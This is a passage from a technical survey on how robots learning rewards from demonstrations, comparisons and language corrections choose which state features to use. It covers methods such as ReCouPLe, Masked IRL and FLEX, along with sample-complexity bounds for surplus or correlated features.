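| Two tasks, no reasons | 95% | 60% | 87% | 17% |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra objective | 94% | 62% | 85% | 29% |
| Two tasks, ReCouPLe | 99% | 82% | 98% | 71% |

An accuracy of 17% is far below chance, so the image models without reasons mostly preferred whichever cube had the familiar colour. The method in the third row, adapted from Pragmatic Feature Preferences, trains the network to express the reason but doesn't stop it from also using colour, which would explain why it helped so little. With four tasks, ReCouPLe reached at least 96% on each task after the swap when it used images. When it used states, it did worse on pulling than the model without reasons, at 86% against 91%.

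A reason by itself probably cannot separate size from colour. The network that processes the trajectories starts with no association between the word "larger" and size, so if the larger cube were red in every training example, the network could learn to associate the word with red. In the two-task tests, the larger cube is red in one task and blue in the other while the reason stays the same, so only size fits the reason in both. All of the ReCouPLe experiments with misleading colours used opposed tasks of this kind. Reasons may help much less when they are given for a single task in which the misleading feature is perfectly correlated with the relevant one.

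More comparisons helped more when they came with reasons. Increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the colour swap from 73% to 91% with ReCouPLe, which uses reasons, and from 57% to 69% without reasons. On this task, 200 comparisons with reasons gave higher accuracy than 2,000 without, but this did not hold for the placing task.

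The strict consistency loss assumes that the two clips differ in little besides the stated reason. In another simulated test, the clips differed in several relevant ways, the reasons varied, and the background colour was the misleading cue. After the researchers swapped the backgrounds, a model trained on one task without reasons was right 23% of the time on the puck-pushing task. ReCouPLe reached 71% with the strict loss and 79% with the looser one.

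A program wrote all these reasons, and for the cubes it always named the feature that decided the preference. Replacing the single sentence with 16 paraphrases slightly improved the accuracy of the strict version, so the exact wording matters little. But a real person might say "it looked better" or name something that did not decide their choice. The researchers also ran all the tests in simulation. They list both points as limitations.

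### Letting the robot ask

In the methods described so far, the person has to notice what the demonstrations or comparisons leave unspecified. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) have the robot find the likely gaps and ask about them. In their example, a person carrying a coffee cup past a laptop concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at 10 cm one time and 50 cm the next.

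They extend the maximum-entropy model with a number βᵢ for how carefully the demonstrator attends to feature i:

P(τ) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁f₁(τ) + β₂w₂f₂(τ) + …)

Here fᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, and wᵢ is its weight in the true reward. If a feature has a high weight and the person attends to it, its value will be similar in every demonstration, so low variance suggests attention. High variance suggests that βᵢwᵢ is near zero, either because the person is indifferent to the laptop (wᵢ = 0) or because they care about it but neglected it (βᵢ = 0). The demonstrations would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is true.

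How much variance counts as high depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to each feature and recorded the variance across sets of ten demonstrations. Irrelevant features also vary widely, so a language model first removes candidates that people are unlikely to care about. The robot then compares the variances in the person's demonstrations with the simulated ones to infer which set of features the person most probably neglected.

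Low variance can also mislead. If the laptop always stands in a far corner, the distance to it may hardly change whether or not anyone pays attention, and the robot would probably not ask about it.

After picking a feature, such as the distance to the laptop, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. Training then gives the new demonstrations a high β for that feature and a low β for the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations. In simulation, this recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features, except when the neglected feature was the height above the table. In that case, the original demonstrations already gave a good reward.

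Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm under three conditions. The robot either only asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In each condition, participants gave three demonstrations for a reward that neglected the person at the table and three for one that neglected the laptop. In the third condition the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the value of the question but not the robot's ability to identify the feature.

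The score is the true reward of the trajectories with the highest learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the best and worst test trajectories. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked and by 0.016 when the robot showed its own attempt. Naming the feature did better than the other two conditions by a statistically significant margin, but the gain is only about 2% of the range.

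Most of that gain seems to come from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all demonstrations equally, the condition in which the robot named the feature also ended with a loss, of 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. They argue that the weighting is justified only after the robot has named a feature, because otherwise one can't know what the person was attending to. On this view, asking is useful mainly because the learner then knows how to interpret the person's demonstrations.

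The participants' movements support this. Their average distance from the named object hardly changed, but they became less consistent on the other features, as one would expect if they had shifted their attention. Naming a feature does not specify how the reward should depend on it, and the participants disagreed about this. Some moved closer to the laptop to show a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as they could.

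*Robots That Know What to Ask* found no significant difference in workload. Five participants preferred the robot to name the feature, five preferred to see its attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons, which are easier to give than demonstrations. In its user study, participants answer ten comparisons per task. The reward leaves either the laptop or the person underspecified, and in some conditions an explanation names that feature first. The software updates its estimate after every answer and adapts the next comparison.

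### Judging one criterion at a time

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan et al., 2026), people judge robot videos on several criteria instead of giving one overall verdict. In one task, the robot moves toast from a tray to a plate. It may pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use a spatula and drop it. Separate judgements on hygiene and plating distinguish these two faults. Annotators named the criteria for this task in their own words, producing 41 different labels and 1,477 judgements from 295 pairs of videos.

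A single reward model takes the videos from two cameras and the name of a criterion, and learns to predict the judgements on that criterion. The policy then receives a target score for each of several criteria. This approach averaged 75% over four tasks on a real arm, with 20 trials per task and method. Learning from overall preferences averaged 34%, with a similar number of judgements on most tasks.

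The method affects the choice of features only indirectly. The word "hygiene" specifies what the score should measure, but the reward model still receives the whole image and can base the score on any part of it. If all the hygienic attempts in the training data happened in brighter light, the model could learn to reward brightness.

The improvement also depends on how the policy uses the reward model's scores. In a simulated task where the robot had to put two objects into the right containers, Torne and colleagues also tried averaging the scores on all criteria into a single number and using it to weight the training examples. The success rate was 18%, compared with 84% when the policy received the separate scores and 79% with overall preferences.

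### How much work people have to do

The methods ask for different amounts of work, and only some of the answers came from people outside the research team:

| Method | What the person supplies | Amount | Who supplied it in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERL | Traces for each missing feature | 4 for a simple feature, 10 in the user study | Researchers; 12 novices in a simulator |
| Environment edits | Rearranged scenes for each feature | Varied | Researchers |
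| ReCouPLe | Comparisons with reasons | 200 to 2,000 per task | A program |
| Targeted questions | Demonstrations focused on a named feature | 3 per feature, about 17 seconds each | 12 people with a real arm |
| Freeform preferences | Criteria and a judgement on each | 239 to 325 pairs of videos per task | Human annotators |

The work in FERL and environment edits grows with the number of features, and a learned feature can be reused in other rewards. Both methods suit a user who wants to correct one or two things about a robot that mostly works. They also need the most preparation, because a FERL trace requires an arm that people can move safely, and an edit requires a virtual scene in which someone has listed every object's attributes.

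Each reason takes only a few words, and although a reward model may need hundreds of comparisons, not all of them need a reason. When a quarter of 1,000 comparisons had reasons, ReCouPLe's accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the colour swap was 78%, compared with 82% when all of them did. The same reasons can also help with related tasks. On a simulated task absent from training, accuracy rose from 55% without reasons to 66% with them.

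Judging on separate criteria takes less time per judgement, because people watch each pair of videos once and answer several questions about it. Torne and colleagues found that each judgement was about 1.85 times faster. With five judgements per pair, as in the toast task, each pair would still take nearly three times as long as with a single overall verdict.

When the feature is already on a list, the robot may not need even three demonstrations. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. If the person says no, the robot could fill in that entry in the mask within seconds. They did not test this idea, because they told all participants in advance that every feature mattered.

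## The case for letting a language model choose

If a robot asks a person about every uncertain feature, it will mostly get predictable answers. Most people don't want a full cup of coffee above their laptop, and few care what colour the table is. Language models learn much of this common knowledge from text, so some researchers use one to fill in the mask in place of a designer or user. Merker and colleagues already used a language model for part of this task, to remove unlikely candidates before the robot asked its question.

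Querying a language model takes seconds, so every instruction can have its own mask, whereas Zhu and colleagues wrote a new list by hand for each task. The model also brings in knowledge from outside the demonstrations, so it can pick the relevant one of two inputs that always change together, which no correlation test can do. ReCouPLe uses written reasons for a similar purpose, but someone has to supply them.

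### First attempts, with policies

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to policies that copy demonstrations, without a reward model. The method, LGA, first turns the camera image into a written list of objects and colours. GPT-4 receives the instruction and outputs whether each object type or colour matters, one at a time. Software then sets everything irrelevant in the image to zero, which amounts to explicit masking.

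The simulated tasks involved 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, with instructions such as picking up something to drink water out of. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, policies trained on the masked images succeeded more often than policies trained on full images. They did about as well as policies based on features that 18 participants had picked by hand. The participants needed much less time when they only had to correct GPT-4's list. Policies that received both the full and masked images also performed better with new colours and extra objects than ordinary imitation did, so the benefit did not depend on removing the rest of the image.

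But an instruction rarely mentions everything a person cares about. If the instruction is to throw away a can, LGA will mask out a drill on the floor, even if the person wants the robot to keep away from electronics. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) look for pairs of demonstrations that differ even though their masked scenes are the same. Something outside the mask must have affected what the person did. GPT-4 compares the two scenes, proposes preferences that could explain the difference, and gives each a probability. The most likely preference determines the new mask, but if the probabilities are too even, the robot asks the person.

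After demonstrations of walking around a drill, a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, also avoided a laptop. The simulated results are weaker. Success tended to be higher than with LGA, but the advantage was statistically significant in only four of nine tasks.

### Proposing features for a reward

A third method from 2024 moved from policies to rewards. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, start with a short list of features and extend it only when it fails to explain the demonstrations. Their method, ALGAE, repeats four steps:

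1. Fit the weights of the current features by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and find the trajectory with the highest reward.
2. Compare this trajectory with the demonstration, and stop if they are close enough.
3. Otherwise, give GPT-4o both trajectories, a description of the scene and the current list, and ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
4. Have GPT-4o write code that computes the feature, and add it to the list.

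In one set of tests, a simulated Jaco arm carried a mug past a laptop and a person. The state had 97 numbers, including the positions and rotations of the arm's joints, and one relevant feature was missing from the list. The table shows how well the robot did when its goal moved to a new place, on a scale from 0 for the worst trajectory under the true reward to 1 for the best:

| Source of the reward | Laptop | Table | Mug upright | Person |
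|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o names features from the task description | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o names features and weights | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| All 97 numbers | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| None (random trajectory) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

A reward learned from all 97 numbers was no better than picking a trajectory at random. Features GPT-4o guessed from the task description did better, although Peng, Li and colleagues found many of them irrelevant. Comparing trajectories helped most with the laptop, but with the person it did no better than the best guess. The experiments also favored ALGAE by using the true features to measure closeness in step 2, which a real robot could not do.

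### How Masked IRL gets its mask

ALGAE builds up a list from almost nothing. Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, instead starts from the full state and has a language model rule inputs out. It uses a Franka arm, with the coffee-mug task and 19-number state described at the start.

For each instruction, GPT-4o receives a prompt that describes the scene and names all 19 numbers. The model must explain whether the robot needs to pay attention to each number, and then give a list of ones and zeros, called a mask. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the three numbers for the hand's position and the three for the laptop, and marks the other 13 as irrelevant.

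The designer also puts a fair amount of knowledge into the prompt. In it, the designer recommends using horizontal distance for bulky objects such as the person, and explains which axis of the hand points upwards out of the mug and how to find the entry of the rotation matrix that measures whether two axes line up. GPT-4o needs this to work out which of nine rotation numbers shows that the mug is upright. Designers still have to explain the state, although they no longer write a mask for each instruction.

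A single reward model serves all instructions. A pretrained language network, which stays fixed, converts the instruction into numbers, and two small networks use these to compute a scale and a shift for every input. The reward model then receives

scale × input + shift

in place of the input itself. With a scale of 0, an input has no effect, so the model could in principle learn to ignore the person whenever the instruction is about the laptop. But it would have to learn this from the demonstrations. The main baseline, LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning), has exactly this network and no mask, which makes it a good test of what the mask adds.

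Training minimises

loss = −log P(demonstrations) + λ × masking penalty

where P comes from the maximum-entropy formula and the penalty is the one for implicit masking. The random changes in the penalty lie between 0 and 1, and Hwang and colleagues set λ to 10 in simulation and to 1 for the real robot.

### Deleting an input or penalising its use

A reward with two inputs shows what the penalty does. Let the current reward be

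r = 2a + 0.5b

and let the mask mark b as irrelevant. If a random change shifts b by 0.4, the reward moves by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and this 0.2 goes into the penalty. A weight of 0.25 on b would halve the cost, and a weight of 0 would remove it. If the demonstrations fit equally well without b, training has every reason to drop it.

The mask settles cases that demonstrations alone leave open. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a cup and a bowl always stand 10 cm apart, so the demonstrations can't show whether the reward depends on the cup, the bowl or both. If the mask marks the bowl as irrelevant, a reward avoids the penalty only if it puts no weight on the bowl.

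Suppose the mask wrongly marks a as irrelevant when the true reward is 2a + 0.5b. With explicit masking, the reward model receives 0 in place of a, so it gives the same reward to two states that differ only in a, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

With implicit masking, a weight of w on a costs 0.5 × |w| on average, since the average shift is 0.5. Suppose the misfit to the demonstrations is k × (w − 2)², where k is larger the more clearly the demonstrations show that a matters. With λ = 1, training minimises

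k × (w − 2)² + 0.5 × |w|

The minimum is at w = 2 − 0.25/k, or at 0 if that number is negative. For k = 1, the weight is 1.75, so the mistaken mask does little harm. For k = 0.25 it is 1, and for k = 0.1 it is 0, as if the designer had deleted the input. A larger λ gives the mask more influence. With λ = 10, the weight is 0 even for k = 1.

The data can override a correct mask in the same way. If the demonstrations contain a strong accidental pattern in b, and nothing else explains them equally well, the model will keep some weight on b. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the mask or the demonstrations are wrong, so the designer has to set λ according to how much they trust each.

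### How many demonstrations the masks saved

In simulation, Hwang and colleagues generated people's preferences from five features: the distances from the hand to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. A simulated person can want more of a feature, want less of it or not care. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which the person cares about none of the features.

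They trained each model on 40 of these preferences and then briefly fine-tuned it on 30 others, with up to 10 demonstrations per preference. They scored each model by its win rate, which is how often the learned reward is higher for the better of two new trajectories with the objects in new places. They tested explicit and implicit masking, each with perfect masks derived from the true preference and with masks from GPT-4o.

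With perfect masks, both kinds of masking beat LC-RL. With GPT-4o's masks, explicit masking did poorly, and the problem worsened with more demonstrations. Implicit masking still matched or beat LC-RL throughout, by up to 15%. It did well with as few as five demonstrations per preference. To match it, explicit masking needed up to 33% more demonstrations and LC-RL up to 4.7 times as many.

The worked example suggests why extra data didn't fix explicit masking. More demonstrations help a penalised model recover from a bad mask, but they can't help a model that never receives the masked input. Hwang and colleagues give much the same explanation.

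They also measured the masks themselves. Precision is the share of inputs marked relevant that really are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant inputs that the mask keeps. The vague instructions in the table left out either the object ("stay close") or the wish ("table"):

| Instruction given to GPT-4o | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Vague | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Vague, then clarified by a language model | 0.71 | 0.88 |

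With clear instructions, about a fifth of the inputs that GPT-4o kept were unnecessary, but it never dropped one that mattered. This is hard to reconcile with the poor results of explicit masking, which also came from clear instructions, because unnecessary inputs alone would leave the reward model no worse off than having no mask. But the table covers only six preferences, each of which depends on a single feature. GPT-4o presumably dropped relevant inputs when an instruction named several features.

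An earlier version of the work supports the idea that the benefit comes from ignoring inputs. In *Masked Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Language Conditioned Reward Learning*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and Bobu used a state of only nine numbers and trained a separate reward model for each preference. The penalty helped most when only one feature mattered, and its advantage shrank as the number of relevant features rose to five, leaving little to ignore.

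### Clarifying vague instructions

The instruction "stay away" doesn't identify the object to avoid, and a single demonstration may fit several objects, so Masked IRL combines the two. GPT-5 receives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same start and end points, and looks for the object that explains the detour. If the demonstration goes around the laptop, GPT-5 clarifies the instruction to "stay away from the laptop", and GPT-4o makes the mask from that. If the detour avoids two objects, GPT-5 can return two instructions, and the reward model trains on both.

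The right instruction was among the answers 76.4% of the time. On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions had a win rate 21.4% higher than LC-RL with vague ones. The training instructions came from the most accurate of five rounds of queries, so results in ordinary use would probably be somewhat worse.

As the table shows, clarifying removed many surplus inputs but also a few relevant ones. When GPT-5 picks the wrong object, the mask excludes the right one. This is another reason to penalize masked inputs rather than delete them, because under a penalty the demonstration that misled GPT-5 can still correct the reward.

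### Tests with a real arm

Two experts then guided a real Franka arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models on preferences absent from training and measured regret, the true reward the robot loses by choosing the trajectory the learned reward ranks highest instead of the best one available.

Masked IRL had 59.4% lower regret than LC-RL when it used perfect masks, and 44.8% lower regret when it used masks from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's masks therefore achieved about three quarters of the reduction that perfect masks did. Masked IRL's rewards also changed less when the researchers added noise to the irrelevant inputs, as the penalty trains them to do.

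The robot only had to choose among recorded test trajectories. A policy that trains on a reward for hours tries far stranger behaviour, such as opening the wrong drawer in experiments by Luo and colleagues. These results do not show how well a masked reward works when a policy trains on it for that long.

### From single objects to kinds of objects

A mask that is right for the objects in the demonstrations can be useless for new ones. For example, if a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the next time the table holds modelling clay and a toothbrush, the reward learned from paintbrushes has no sensible value for either object.

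*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses GPT-4o to infer the purpose of the demonstrations by comparing them with the shortest paths, much as Masked IRL does. In this case the purpose might be "pack art supplies". GPT-4o then decides whether each new object serves that purpose. An object that does, such as the clay, takes the place of the paintbrush in the state, and the old reward applies without retraining. Other objects, such as the toothbrush, go into a class of distractors.

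In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, Amin and colleagues' method picked the better trajectory more often than matching objects by appearance or by name. Its advantage over the next best method was about 20% for packing a bag and filling a drawer, and 7% for carrying a mug and sweeping around a spill. The method depends on inferring a purpose of the right breadth. For example, clay should be packed if the purpose is "pack art supplies" but not if it is "pack painting supplies". The method does not yet check whether the language model is unsure.

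### Correcting the features in words

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) combines adding, widening and masking in one method, FLEX. A person's spoken or typed corrections determine the list of features, and demonstrations determine the weights. The reasoning is that a correction such as "don't spill coffee on my laptop" identifies the feature directly, whereas a demonstration better shows how much distance is enough.

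After each correction, GPT-4o edits the list in three steps:

1. Add. If the current features don't cover the correction, GPT-4o names one new feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and writes code for it.
2. Generalise. GPT-4o infers the purpose of the correction and widens features to match, so the distance to the laptop may become the distance to electronic devices.
3. Mask. For each feature in turn, GPT-4o answers whether the reward still needs it, and the irrelevant ones go.

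Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then fits weights for the remaining features. Masking is explicit here, as in Masked IRL's explicit variant, but wrongly masking a feature is easier to repair because a later correction can put the feature back.

The first tests took place on a grid of 9 by 9 squares, where a robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle, for example, while a fridge served as a distractor. The correction was always the same, "Don't burn yourself on the stove", but the starting list differed, so each scenario required different edits. ALGAE served as a method that only adds. Another baseline listed every feature it could and then masked, and a third asked GPT-4o for the whole new list in one go. The table gives the true reward on the same scale from 0 to 1, averaged over this kitchen and a similar world with dangerous terrain:

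| Edits required | ALGAE | List all, then mask | Single request | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add, generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add, mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask, generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

Masking alone helps little when the remaining features are too narrow. The single request did badly on the simplest scenario and almost perfectly on a harder one, so the results did not depend only on the language model's knowledge. Splitting the question into smaller ones also helped. For the same reason, the mask step uses a separate question for each feature, which gave more consistent answers than requesting the whole mask at once.

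### How a wrong feature stays hidden

The second set of tests used a simulated Franka arm and five corrections in a row, with different objects on the table each time. In the coffee version, the person only wants to protect electronics. At first the table holds just a bowl, and the person asks the robot to go near it, thinking that the bowl matters. Then a laptop appears, and the person asks the robot not to spill coffee on it. When the bowl later stands in the same place as the laptop, the two features would move the arm in opposite directions, and the person tells the robot to ignore the bowl.

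In the fourth stage, a phone lies where the laptop is. The list of features doesn't include the phone, but the robot avoids it by avoiding the laptop, so the person has nothing to correct. The omission only becomes visible in the fifth stage, when the laptop is gone and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. This is another case of inputs that always change together, and a person who judges only the robot's behaviour cannot notice the missing feature in time.

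FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it through later stages. The baselines got worse as corrections accumulated, because they added irrelevant features or kept ones that were too narrow.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm, based on a preference assigned in advance. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task, understanding their intent and leaving other behaviour unchanged. Compared with the method that lists everything and then masks, the only significant difference was in understanding intent. The researchers kept the study in simulation because some baselines moved the arm erratically. They later combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real Franka, and FLEX again recovered the reward by the end of the sequence.

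*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* also reports how often each step went wrong when run alone in the grid scenarios. The error rate over 105 trials was 8.6% for adding, 5.7% for generalising and 3.8% for masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. Judging by the high rewards in the table, many such errors do little damage. Some corrections also concern feature weights, which FLEX ignores. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" calls for more weight on a feature that is already on the list.

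### Tidy inputs and familiar tasks

All these reward methods require someone to first turn the scene into a short list of named quantities. Masked IRL's 19 numbers include no joint angles, so the designers had left out most of the information about the arm before GPT-4o chose anything. The experiments therefore don't show whether a language model would leave out that information by itself. A real robot also needs a way to track the laptop and the person and label them correctly.

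FLEX depends on labels even more. Its scene description lists properties for each object, such as "rectangular, metal, electronic" for the laptop, and the prompt allows GPT-4o to generalise only along listed properties. Whoever chose to list "electronic" had therefore already done part of the generalising.

With raw images, other networks have to supply the labels. LGA took perfect object outlines from the simulator. When Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues moved to a real Spot robot, most failures occurred because the software found an object but could not describe it well. *LENS* (2026), which is built for planning and control, uses vision-language models to remove irrelevant objects from cluttered scenes and merge objects that work as a unit before a robot plans its movements. It does not carry over what it learned from one run to the next.

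Some relevant features are also hard to put into words. FLEX was tested with rigid objects and slow movements, and its developers expect that soft objects or fast motion would need other kinds of input. A designer would find the neatness of a folded towel as hard to describe to GPT-4o as to include in a list of features.

The range of tasks is narrow as well. ALGAE, Masked IRL and FLEX all test a robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop, and the last two come from the same laboratory at MIT. Common knowledge is unusually reliable about the risk of spilling coffee, but less reliable about personal wishes, such as keeping the mug on the left because of a sore shoulder. FLEX reports that its method breaks down for preferences that are personal or counterintuitive. Masked IRL has less of this problem because its clear instructions state the preference, and GPT-4o only has to find the matching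 inputs.

The language models in these experiments were mostly GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind current models. Newer models would probably produce more accurate masks from the same prompts, which would reduce the advantage of a penalty over deletion. They still couldn't infer a preference that appears in neither the instruction nor the demonstrations, so the robot would have to ask about it.

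## What surplus and missing inputs cost in theory

Designers who pick inputs by hand worry mainly about surplus inputs, while those who give the reward model every available input worry about leaving something out. Surplus inputs usually mean that the robot needs more data, but a missing input may cause an error that no amount of data can remove.

*Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2023) explains how surplus features affect ordinary reinforcement learning. A model that is linear in some features is also linear in any longer list that contains them, but learning with the longer list can take far more data.

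### A bound on the number of demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many demonstrations are enough. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. They add up each feature's values over an attempt, discounting later steps by γ. A policy's expected reward is then the weighted sum of its average feature totals. A robot that closely matches the expert's averages must therefore earn nearly as much reward as the expert, whatever the weights are.

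The robot has to estimate these averages from m demonstrations. The bound on m follows in four steps:

1. Multiply each total by 1 − γ, so that it lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the estimate for one feature is off by more than t is at most 2 exp(−2t²m).
2. With k features, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than t is at most k times as large, or 2k exp(−2t²m).
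3. The distance between two lists of k numbers is at most √k times the largest single difference. Let ε be the loss of reward one is willing to accept, and reserve half of it for errors in the estimates. Each total then has to be accurate to within ε/(2√k), so t = (1 − γ)ε/(2√k).
4. Set the probability in step 2 equal to δ, the accepted risk of failure, and solve for m.

The result is

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

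In a block-lifting task, k is 3 if the only input is the block's position relative to the gripper, and 27 if the 24 numbers that describe the arm's state are added. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 13 times as high for 27 features as for 3.

Most of this increase comes from the method of proof. Three years later, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoided the √k in step 3. Because the weights add up to at most 1, the error in the reward can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. Their bound is

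m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is at most ε/3, so the number of features matters only through the logarithm. They proved this for their own algorithm but believe the analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's. The table gives both bounds for a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible reward:

| Bound | 3 features | 27 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 2,900 | 37,700 | 13 |
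| Syed and Schapire | 8,600 | 12,600 | 1.5 |

These numbers of demonstrations are sufficient, but far fewer may be enough. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used 15 features and one two-minute demonstration of each of five driving styles. The learned policies reproduced all five styles, as judged by eye.

They also tested surplus features on a grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. On average, only about a tenth of the regions affected the reward. The algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when these regions were specified in advance. But even with all 64 features, a few demonstrations brought it close to the expert's performance.

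*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a more recent test of an algorithm that infers another agent's reward, using added features whose true weight was zero. The score was −131.8 with two such features and −130.9 with five, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

### When the robot cannot match the expert

Both bounds assume that the robot can match the expert on every feature. If it can't, surplus features can do harm even with unlimited demonstrations. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies experts whose behaviour the robot may be unable to reproduce. It seeks a policy that does well under every reward in a class that must include the true one. Adding inputs enlarges this class, so the policy also has to do well under rewards that nobody intended.

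For example, suppose the robot's body forces a trade-off in which falling short of the expert by x on the block's height means falling short by 1 − x on elbow posture. If the reward might depend on either, the safest choice is x = 0.5, which limits the loss to 0.5 in both cases. If the true reward depends only on the block's height, the robot still loses 0.5. Without the elbow feature, it would choose x = 0 and lose nothing.

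### Which learners can ignore irrelevant inputs

Similar results exist for learning from comparisons. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley–Terry formula is logistic regression, a standard classification method, applied to the difference between the two clips' features. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, analysed logistic regression with n inputs, only a few of which matter.

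He compared two penalties on the weights. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of their squares, which makes weights smaller but rarely zero. With L1, the number of examples sufficient for learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. With L2, the number needed on some problems grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even though a single input determines the answer.

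In Ng's simulations with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version still made few errors when there were 1,000 inputs, while the L2 version's error rate approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Ng traces the problem to rotational invariance. A learner is rotationally invariant if rotating all the data around the origin leaves its predictions unchanged. If the two inputs are the heights of the block and the elbow, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures, one proportional to their sum and the other to their difference. A rotationally invariant learner doesn't favor rewards that depend on the block's height alone over rewards that depend on one of the mixtures, so it can't use the fact that only one of the original inputs matters.

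According to Ng, neural networks trained in the usual way are rotationally invariant if their initial weights come from a distribution that is the same in all directions. His lower bound therefore applies fairly well to a small discriminator trained from scratch on a list of joint angles and positions. We can infer little from it about models such as Robometer, which start from a pretrained network. Even for small networks, common training methods such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the invariance. The bound also describes the worst case, and many real tasks may be easier.

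The masking penalty in Masked IRL also breaks the invariance, because it applies to individual inputs. That removes the obstacle but doesn't prove that data needs grow only logarithmically, since Ng's positive result covers only logistic regression and similar linear models. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) develops a theory for learning from comparisons under the same assumption that only a few of the reward's weights are nonzero.

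### Two features that always agree

Demonstrations can't separate inputs that always change together, such as the positions of the cup and bowl in the example from Dai and colleagues, and comparisons have the same problem. Suppose people compare clips of a robot picking up one of two cubes, and the reward model is

r = w₁ × size + w₂ × redness

where size is 1 for the larger cube and 0 for the smaller, and redness is 1 for red and 0 for blue. If the larger cube is red in every comparison, picking it up leads by w₁ + w₂. Suppose people prefer this 95% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, w₁ + w₂ must then be about 3, but the comparisons don't show how to divide the 3 between the two weights. If the colours are later swapped, the lead becomes w₁ − w₂:

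| Weight on size | Weight on redness | Larger cube preferred, usual colours | Larger cube preferred, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

A million such comparisons would determine the sum of the weights very precisely but give no information about their difference. Held-out comparisons with the usual colours wouldn't reveal this problem, so it can lead to the reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues studied in experiments.

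Regularisation doesn't solve this. An L2 penalty favours the even split, because 1.5² + 1.5² is half of 3². An L1 penalty is 3 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish between them. This is consistent with Ng's guarantee for L1, which covers only new examples from the same source as the training data.

If the features agree only most of the time, all the information about the difference between their weights comes from the exceptions. Suppose the larger cube is red in 950 of 1,000 comparisons. Those 950 depend only on w₁ + w₂, and the other 50 depend only on w₁ − w₂. The robot therefore has to learn the role of colour from 50 comparisons.

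Other kinds of data, such as the environment edits of Ngui and colleagues, can separate such features. A mask that removes redness also separates them, leaving w₁ = 3 as the only solution. But if the designer removes size by mistake, w₂ = 3 fits the comparisons equally well, and the robot will usually choose the wrong cube after the swap.

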